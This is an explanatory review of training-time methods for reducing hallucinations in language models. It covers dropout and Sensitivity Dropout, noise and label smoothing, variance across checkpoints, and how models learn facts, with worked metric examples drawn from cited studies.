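# Reducing hallucinations by changing how language models are trained: dropout, variance reduction and the evidence on generalisation

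## What counts as a hallucination, and where in training can it be addressed?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. These models sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently and confidently as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

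Many remedies for hallucination work on the finished model, for instance by looking facts up or checking the answer before a user sees it. Others change the training itself, in the hope that the model will produce fewer false statements. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known training method based on dropout, which sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. Their method, Sensitivity Dropout, zeroes whichever coordinates of the model's internal summary of a sentence vary most between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Whether any such method works depends partly on how hallucination is defined.

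### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through the network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. This loss depends only on how well the network predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its text well will make some kinds of error even if the text contains none. They compare generating valid statements with the easier task of labelling statements as valid or invalid, and show that the rate of invalid output is at least roughly twice the rate of mislabelling. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the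 birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. At this stage a developer can change the text, the loss, when training stops, and the regularisation, which is any constraint, such as dropout, that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely or drifting too far. Some teams later repeat the process on a new body of text, such as medical papers, which is called continual training.

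Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the pretrained weights and uses a much smaller set of example prompts and answers, so that the model responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. The loss is usually the same next-token loss. SFT leaves more room for choice than pretraining, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three of the options. The first is to leave out examples whose facts the model does not already hold. The second is to limit which weights the optimiser may update, for example by freezing everything except the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The third is self-distillation, which adds a second term to the loss, so that training minimises L(task) + λ·L(distillation). The added term grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of an earlier copy of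 itself, and λ sets its weight.

In the last stage the model writes its own answers, and training makes answers that score well more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scores come from human preferences; in a variant called RLAIF an AI system judges the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate score. The main thing to change is the reward. If a right answer gets one point and any other reply gets nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make this point about benchmark scoring, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. A developer can instead subtract points for wrong answers, or give credit for abstention (declining to answer or admitting not to know).

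### Methods that leave the weights alone

After training, the weights are fixed, so developers have to apply any intervention again for each request. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on such interventions and their foundations. Retrieval adds documents to the model's input. Decoding methods change the scores used to pick the next token, and steering methods edit the network's internal activations while it runs. Other systems revise the claims in a finished draft or withhold the answer. Detection only flags a doubtful answer and leaves someone else to decide what to do about it.

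In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) call changes to data or training "prevention" and repairs to output "mitigation". Retrieval can supply last week's news, which adjusting dropout cannot, but it adds work to every request, while a change in training adds work only once. Prevention and mitigation combine easily, and Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say that their method does not replace repairs made afterwards.

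### Four meanings of one word

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Most studies measure something narrower, and their definitions vary.

In the plainest sense, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, and graded replies against reference answers. This grading is reliable only if the reference answers are correct, and they estimate an error rate of about 3% in theirs.

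When a user supplies a document, a hallucination can instead be a statement that contradicts the document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text claiming that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where, according to the text, the games took place and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but counts as a hallucination in this sense. The paper also gives the reverse case, in which a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris games that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classifies it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.

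A confabulation is a hallucination that varies when someone asks the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception. Sensitivity Dropout's stated target is confabulations.

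Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, to mean a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question that the model answered correctly before. This measures forgetting and excludes questions that the model always got wrong.

A model can do well under one of these definitions and badly under another. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, and further training makes it give the same wrong answer every time, it no longer confabulates but has become less truthful. A model that fine-tuning leaves unchanged has forgotten nothing, but it still produces every falsehood it did before. Training a model to follow documents closely will make it more faithful, but will also lead it to repeat their mistakes. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office when the question is who holds it today.

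In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, those that a model states without suitable qualification. Under this definition, a model can hallucinate less by hedging its errors, which may well be useful to a reader even if the model gets no more answers right.

### Three kinds of variance

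Several training methods aim at stability, and the word "variance" is similarly ambiguous. Confabulation concerns variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. These answers can differ even when the weights stay fixed, because the system draws each token at random from the predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws.

Variance across checkpoints is how much a model's score on the same test changes during training. Researchers measure it by saving the weights at several points in one training run and testing each copy. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues did this with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints of models from Pythia, a family of open models released for research on training, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights.

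The remaining kind appears when someone retrains the same design from scratch with a different random seed, which affects things like the order of the data. Few groups can afford to do this for large models. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

A model can be consistent in one way but not in others. Its answers to the same question may vary from sample to sample but in the same proportions at every checkpoint, so that its score hardly changes. It may also answer consistently at each checkpoint but switch to a different answer at the next. And if a team trains one model with a new method and one without it, the difference between the two may be due to the random seed. None of these three kinds of variation measures the error rate, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

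### What the measures count

For questions with a single answer, a grader sorts replies into right, wrong and declined. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Accuracy among attempted answers is the number of right answers divided by the total of right and wrong answers. The abstention rate is the share of questions the model declined. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After further training, it gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and declines 35.

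| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | worse |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 15% | better |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 60% | 76.9% | better |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 35% | depends on which questions |
| F-score | 60.0 | 60.6 | almost unchanged |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 30% | better |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 35 | better |

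Wei and colleagues' F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy among attempted answers. The last two rows use measures from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law and health. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially, so the first model scores 100% even though most of its answers are correct. The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100.

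Whether the second model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points, the model scores 60 − 40p before the training and 50 − 15p after it. The second score is higher when p exceeds 0.4. If errors carry no penalty, the score falls from 60 to 50, so the training appears to have failed.

The counts are no evidence that the model has learned any facts. If its underlying answers stayed the same, the 35 refusals replaced 25 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Refusing 35 questions at random would on average have removed 14 wrong answers and 21 right ones, leaving accuracy among attempted answers at 60%. So if the underlying answers didn't change, the model was more likely to refuse questions it would have got wrong, though it also lost one in six of its right answers. But the training may also have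 erased some facts and added others, which only a question-by-question comparison would show.

Real models show the same split. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35%. GPT-4o leads on accuracy and narrowly on F-score. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the order reverses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2 per 100 questions against −22.6 for GPT-4o.

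Calibration and discrimination can't be measured from counts alone, because both depend on the confidence attached to each answer. That confidence can be a percentage the model gives when asked, or the share of its replies that agree when it is asked the same question many times. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches the frequency of right answers, and discrimination is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The first model in the example could be such a model. If it still attached 0.6 to every answer after the training, when 77% of its attempts are right, its calibration would be worse even though its answers were more reliable. Researchers often report discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a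 randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the usual formula, H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means that one continuation has most of the probability, but that continuation may be a common misconception. High entropy can be harmless, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before they compute the entropy, which raised the average AUROC for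 predicting wrong answers from 0.691 to 0.790.

Three further tests recur in this literature. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of individual factual claims in a generated text that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. It leaves out refusals, and a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated text in question answering, dialogue and summaries, which is a different skill from avoiding hallucinations in its own writing. SelfCheckGPT scores how well an answer agrees with other answers the same model gives to the same prompt. It uses no outside source, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time can pass.

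## Does ordinary dropout or added noise reduce hallucinations?

Sensitivity Dropout is a variation on ordinary dropout, which switches off values at random, so judging it requires knowing how much ordinary dropout already reduces hallucinations. There is hardly any evidence on this for facts that a model has to recall from its weights. The clearest direct comparison comes from models that describe images, where dropout helped one model and barely changed another.

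### How standard dropout works

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which combines the outputs of the units before it. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe a procedure that temporarily removes some of these units. For each training example, it draws a random mask with one entry m per unit, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. A unit's output h becomes m·h/(1 − p), where dividing by 1 − p keeps the average over many masks equal to h. The optimiser updates only the weights attached to the remaining units.

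Suppose four units output 2, 1, 4 and 3, and a unit in the next layer adds them to get 10. With p = 0.5, one mask might be 1, 0, 1, 0. Dropout then keeps the 2 and the 4 and doubles them to 4 and 8, so the sum is 12. For the next example the mask might be 0, 1, 0, 1, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. The average sum over all 16 possible masks is 10. At a rate of 0.1, which is more typical of language models, dropout multiplies the outputs it keeps by only 1.11, and it keeps all four about two-thirds of the time.

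Dropout is turned off after training. Every unit is then used without rescaling, so dropout adds no randomness to the answers a user sees. Srivastava and colleagues mainly describe an equivalent version, which doesn't rescale the kept units during training and instead scales down the weights afterwards. They also use p for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas today it usually means the probability of dropping one.

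They argue that dropout reduces co-adaptation, in which a unit learns to correct the mistakes of particular other units. A co-adapted network may fit the training data very well but fail on new data. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so a unit can't depend on particular others being present and has to learn something useful by itself. In a small network trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, individual units learned to detect edges, strokes and spots when dropout was used, but learned no recognisable features without it. A larger network that classified the digits had a test error of 1.62% with a standard penalty on large weights and 1.25% when dropout was added.

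Dropout didn't help with 100 or 500 training images, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With more images, the gain from dropout grew, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem.

None of this is strong evidence about facts. A network can learn the general shape of a 7 from many examples, but it can only memorise an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, and dropout makes memorising harder. The classical case for dropout is therefore weakest for arbitrary facts, where Kalai and colleagues expect the most hallucinations.

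### Why many large models do without it in pretraining

A model that overfits predicts its training text better than new text. In a single pass over a huge body of text, nearly every passage is new when the model reaches it, so dropout has little overfitting to reduce. It still slows training, because it makes each update noisier. Srivastava and colleagues found that their networks typically took two to three times longer to train with dropout.

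Developers have changed their use of dropout accordingly. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, all used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA, a later open model, reported no dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether omitting dropout was right. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text with a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1. They also pretrained Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, which predict the next token, with a rate of 0 or 0.3. Other Pythia models had "early dropout", which stopped after the first 35% of training.

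The models without dropout did better on every measure of capability. They predicted held-out text with a lower loss, and the Pythia models more often assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical counterpart. After fine-tuning, BERT trained without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with early dropout also did worse than those trained with none. Liu and colleagues tried a rate of 0.15 on the larger Pythia model, averaging over three seeds, and found that dropout still hurt performance, but less than at 0.3.

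The co-adaptation argument leads to two opposite predictions about how dropout affects hallucination, which is another reason to study stored facts. If dropout makes a model less sensitive to the wording of a question, the model should answer more consistently and hallucinate less. But dropout may lead the model to store several independent copies of the same fact, one for each way of reaching it, and these copies may disagree.

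Liu and colleagues edited facts in the BERT models. For relations such as a country and its capital, they shuffled the answers within each relation and trained the model to give the new, usually false, answers. They then checked whether it gave the new answer to phrasings not used in the editing. With MEND, which turns the fine-tuning gradient into a targeted change of the weights, edits succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant over five seeds (p < 0.0001), though they describe these models as only "slightly more editable". With ReFT, which adjusts the model's internal representations and leaves the weights unchanged, they found no significant difference.

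The MEND result fits the idea that dropout spreads copies of a fact across the network, but it is only indirect evidence about hallucination. An easily edited model can be edited to state a false fact as readily as a true one, and the experiment did not count each model's false statements before editing. The question-answering test doesn't supply that count either, because the answers were in the passage. So the study gives good reason to omit dropout from single-pass pretraining, at least for models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but it doesn't show how omitting dropout affects hallucination.

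It also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, where developers often go through a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, whether or not they had pretrained it with dropout.

### Dropout in models that describe images

A vision-language model has an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process like words. These models often mention things that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this error to the projector, which can associate irrelevant visual features too strongly with particular words.

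Their method, AdaVIB, adds random noise to the projector's output during training. The projector learns a mean and a spread for each output value, then samples from that distribution. An extra loss term, weighted by β, limits how much information about the image the projector passes on. β is larger for images whose vectors very closely match only a few words, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. At test time the model uses the mean without noise, just as dropout is turned off after training.

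For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the projector with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1, either on its input or on its output. They used two models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, training on 5,000 image-text pairs and testing on 5,000 other images. They measured hallucinations with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the image. CHAIR_S is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR_I is the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent.

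| Training of the projector | LLaVA, CHAIR_S | LLaVA, CHAIR_I | MiniGPT-4, CHAIR_S | MiniGPT-4, CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 10.8 | 27.1 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 26.7 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| With dropout on the input | 23.4 | 6.4 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| With dropout on the output | 22.7 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| AdaVIB without the random draw | 22.3 | 6.4 | 18.5 | 6.2 |
| AdaVIB | 18.4 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 5.2 |

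For LLaVA, dropout lowered CHAIR_S by 3.3 or 4 points, and AdaVIB lowered it by 8.3. Fine-tuning alone had already lowered it by 21.1 points, so most of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning. For MiniGPT-4, dropout lowered the score by less than one point. With 5,000 descriptions per setting, the difference between two such percentages would have a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of images, if the two sets of descriptions were independent. The MiniGPT-4 result could therefore easily be chance. The LLaVA result is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but Bai and colleagues give only one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs.

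The random draw seems to matter in AdaVIB, because without it the method did about as well as ordinary dropout. The difference between the two models is also consistent with overfitting, since LLaVA had 25.2 million trainable weights in this experiment and MiniGPT-4 had 6.3 million. But two models are too few to establish that explanation.

CHAIR also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. Bai and colleagues separately tested models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. AdaVIB beat plain fine-tuning on these questions, but they did not include the dropout versions in this test.

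Even a solid gain here would be weak evidence about factual recall. If a model describes a picture of a kitchen and adds a kettle, the picture shows that there isn't one. This error is close to contradicting a supplied document, and a projector that relies less on a few misleading features can plausibly reduce it. But when a model gets someone's birthday wrong, the prompt doesn't contain the right date, and if the weights don't either, making the network less dependent on particular units won't add it.

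### Dropout and noise in fine-tuning

Dropout seems most likely to help a language model during fine-tuning, because the datasets are small. A search found work on dropout in adapters, label smoothing and noise on embeddings, but no controlled tests that measured their effect on factual recall. A test could easily fine-tune the same model on the same data with several seeds, change only the dropout rate or the noise, and count right, wrong and declined answers to questions asked without a source text.

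Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small extra matrices that they train while the original weights stay frozen. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) applies dropout to these matrices. On a test of recognising paraphrases, performance rose and then fell as the dropout rate increased. *FedLoDrop* (2025) randomly drops rows and columns of the adapter matrices when many devices train a model together, also to limit overfitting.

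The effect of dropout also depends on the length of training. *ALLoRA* (2024) reports an experiment with a small image classifier, pretrained on 4,096 handwritten digits and fine-tuned with an adapter on 512 more. High dropout gave the worst accuracy after a short run and the best after a long one. If language models behave the same way, a developer who fine-tunes for only one or two passes over the data may lose accuracy by adding dropout.

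Noise can also be added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, as Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did during fine-tuning in *NEFTune*. When LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding noise raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.79% to 64.69%. AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge may prefer a fuller or better organised answer that is no more accurate, so the higher score doesn't show whether the model became more truthful.

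### Softer targets

Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the network. Normally the token that came next has a target probability of 1 and all others have 0. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the right token gets 1 − ε + ε/V and every other token gets ε/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is typically 0.1. With that ε and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the targets are 0.900002 and 0.000002. Pushing a probability all the way to 1 therefore no longer minimises the loss. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows that label smoothing amounts to a weighted version of the ordinary loss plus a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution.

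Label smoothing is meant to improve calibration, and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that it does bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. But it may not change the answers at all. If a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 0.97 and smoothing lowers that to 0.88, the model will still usually give the wrong birthday. Lower confidence helps a system decide when to abstain only if it falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. There is no particular reason to expect that, because the penalty treats all tokens alike.

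Label smoothing may not even improve calibration in some language models. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), the size of a model's internal vectors limits how low the entropy of its predictions can go. Some models with large vocabularies therefore can't become very overconfident, which leaves little for smoothing to correct.

A more selective approach takes the softer targets from another model. In "The student did well in ...", the next word could be "physics" or "maths", and a larger teacher model can divide the probability between them. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) added a loss term that trains a smaller student model to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned three student models, from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, on general instructions, then had them summarise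 news articles.

The changes were small. On one set of BBC articles, the share of Llama-2's summaries that an automated checker judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% at the strongest setting. The standard deviations across runs were 1.7 and 1.5 points. Llama-2's score on a different detector, based on the model's attention to the article, fell from 91.2% to 89.7%. Qwen2.5 improved on both, by 1.6 and 2 points. The runs differed in learning rate and batch size, so the standard deviations reflect those differences as well as chance.

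One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge faithfulness. The article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is joining Sale Sharks. The ordinary model wrote a history of the club instead. The distilled model summarised the news but added that he had signed a "two-year contract", although the article as printed doesn't give the contract's length. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but it is a hallucination under their own definition.

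Nguyen and colleagues say they did not examine errors about the world, and that a student may inherit its teacher's mistakes. Earlier work on translation gives some reason to worry. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that hallucinations can increase when a student trains on translations written by its teacher. Nguyen and colleagues used teacher-written text for Llama-2, but used only the teacher's probabilities for the other two students.

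## Do hallucinations rise and fall during training, and would steadier training reduce them?

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found that measures of hallucination keep rising and falling while a model trains. Other work confirms that models gain and lose individual answers until late in training. Sensitivity Dropout is meant to reduce these swings by dropping the coordinates that change most between checkpoints, whereas ordinary dropout treats every unit alike. But steadying a model may settle an unstable answer on the wrong version, and it doesn't correct facts that the model gets wrong throughout training.

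### The checkpoint studies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) first reported the pattern in *The Dawn After the Dark*. They tested 11 checkpoints of Baichuan 2, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights, saved at points from 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens into pretraining. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 questions, about 200 in each of five domains. GPT-4 split the answers into factual statements and judged each one, agreeing with human annotators more than 90% of the time. Their hallucination rate is the average of the share of statements that are false and the share of answers with at least one false statement.

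The model's scores on general benchmarks improved during training, but its hallucination rate went up and down. Over the whole run, the rate fell in biomedicine, science and open-domain questions and rose in finance and education. However, Li and colleagues had kept only questions to which ChatGPT gave three dissimilar answers, and results on such questions probably fluctuate more than results on an ordinary test.

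Mohammadzadeh and colleagues set out to confirm this on 16 Pythia models, using 20 checkpoints of each. They used SelfCheckGPT, on which a higher score means more self-contradiction, and three scores from HaluEval's question-answering test. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, and ROUGE-1, which counts the words a model's summary shares with a reference summary. In their plots, the scores oscillate from the first checkpoint to the last, even though the training loss converges. Model size made almost no difference to SelfCheckGPT scores, and the best exact-match scores on HaluEval came before the end of training. They conclude that developers can't use training loss alone to decide when to stop training.

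That conclusion is reasonable, because the training loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. The plots are weaker evidence about hallucination itself, because none of these measures counts false statements in a model's own answers to factual questions. Perplexity also fluctuates, so the fluctuations aren't specific to falsehoods. Surprisingly, a model with 12 billion weights is hardly more self-consistent than one with 70 million. Li and colleagues found that larger versions of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat hallucinated less than smaller ones, so self-consistency may not track factual accuracy in the plotted models.

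A model's best score can come early in training even if the model did not get worse afterwards. If 20 scores fluctuate randomly around a constant level, the last one will be the highest only one time in 20.

### How much of the movement is noise?

On a small test set, a few changed answers can visibly move a model's score. If a fifth of its answers switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, in random directions, the net change has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points on 200 questions and 0.6 points on 5,000. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues don't state how many test items they used at each checkpoint. They also don't explain whether the standard deviation shown by the shaded bands around their curves is taken across questions, repeated runs or something else.

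Sampled answers add more noise. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 200 questions right, the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint has a standard deviation of 5 points. Graders make mistakes as well. A high learning rate, meaning that the optimiser changes the weights a lot at each step, can also make a model swing back and forth around a good solution. Repeated measurements could separate these causes:

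| Possible cause | Measurement that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Test one checkpoint several times with different sampling seeds |
| Small test set | Test all checkpoints on two separate sets of questions and see whether the dips coincide |
| Noisy grading | Grade the same saved answers again, by another method or by hand |
| Learning rate | Train on briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the rate to almost zero, then test |
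| Order of the training data | Repeat the run with other seeds and see whether the dips move |

The last of these would take fairly little extra compute for Pythia, because *PolyPythias* already provides the extra training runs. *PolyPythias* found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how much scores on general benchmarks vary within a training run and between runs. It trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten differing in their initial weights and ten in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied most over the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary most between these models, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, so some benchmarks are noisier than others whatever the source of the variation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy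 varied by up to 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints.

Noise of this size can reverse a comparison between two training methods. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial sequences first helps it. For one type of sequence, it compared the effect at a single checkpoint with the average effect over several, in 12 combinations of model and data. On a test of grammar, half of the effects changed sign. One model gained 2.93 points at the single checkpoint but lost 0.28 points on average. None of the effects changed sign when scores were averaged over several other tasks. A trial of Sensitivity Dropout that compares only final checkpoints could get the direction of the effect wrong in the same way.

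Some of the movement in scores is real, however. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion weights, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores kept fluctuating in eight of nine types of task, all except translation. The models' answers to many multiple-choice questions kept switching between right and wrong long after the early stages of training. These tests require an exact match with the right option, so grading errors can't explain much of the switching. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, larger models did not switch less than smaller ones.

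### Steady and fluctuating errors

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 facts at each of 20 checkpoints. The model gets 60 right every time and 20 wrong every time. Each of the other 20 is right at half of the checkpoints. Average accuracy is 70%, but how much it varies between checkpoints depends on whether the unstable facts change together. If they switch independently, accuracy will typically range from about 66% to 74%. If they all switch together, it will jump between 60% and 80%. If ten of them are right at every checkpoint, but not always the same ten, accuracy will stay at exactly 70% and a plot of it won't show the instability.

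Now suppose that a new training method stops the switching. If all 20 unstable facts settle on the right answer, accuracy rises to 80%. If they all settle on a wrong one, it falls to 60%, and if each settles at random, it stays at about 70%. Variation between checkpoints disappears in every case, so the researcher can't tell from a drop in variance which of these happened. Accuracy can't exceed 80%, because the 20 steady errors remain.

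If the training text keeps stating a fact correctly, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards the right answer, so the model may end up getting more than half of the unstable facts right. That push comes from the text, though, and choosing which coordinates to switch off by how much they vary adds no information about which answer is true.

In small models, steady errors are probably much more common than in this example. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia's 1.4-billion-weight model got 8.7% right on PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects. If accuracy was about the same at neighbouring checkpoints, and every right answer came from a fact the model gets right half the time, those facts would make up 17.4% of the test and the other 82.6% would be wrong throughout. If the model always gets some facts right, the unstable share is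 even smaller.

The two kinds of error also seem to affect different facts. On PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text, the same Pythia model got 67% right. Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on Wikipedia and found that the models learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that models learn many frequent facts early. A model can only forget facts it has learned, so instability mostly affects facts that appear often enough to be learned. Errors about birthdays that appear once in the training text, where Kalai and colleagues expect the most hallucinations, are more likely to be steady.

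### How confident errors appear alongside knowledge

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model on invented biographies so that they would know every fact it had seen. The biographies described 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. The researchers had 25 sentence templates for stating each attribute. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and the other five in testing, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. The model had 44 million weights and trained for 16,000 steps, with the sentences in each biography in random order.

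Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss only on the attribute values. A model that has learned how common each value is, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the values, which they call the no-knowledge baseline. For a degree subject drawn evenly from 100 options, this baseline is ln 100, or about 4.6.

The model reached the baseline quickly and then stayed there for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. While the loss was flat, the attention layers were learning to carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. The model began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

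Confident errors appeared at almost the same time. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people who were absent from its training data. Soon after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above the baseline, which means the model would have done better by guessing according to how common each value is. For instance, it might give one of them a high probability of having studied statistics when the right figure is 1%. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" in this narrower sense, for overconfident predictions about people outside the training data. The model was still less confident about these people than about those it was trained on, so its confidence could help separate true answers from invented ones.

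These errors arise as the model gets better at its task, so instability doesn't explain them. Every biography in the training data gives a value for every attribute, so the model is never trained on a missing one. Stopping training at the end of the plateau would avoid the confident errors, but the model wouldn't have learned any facts about individual people.

The same experiments show how real instability can arise. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the new data, reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network with no attention layers behaved similarly,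 so the researchers attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, where the associations are stored. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen, but only rarely, caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on 120,000 of them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

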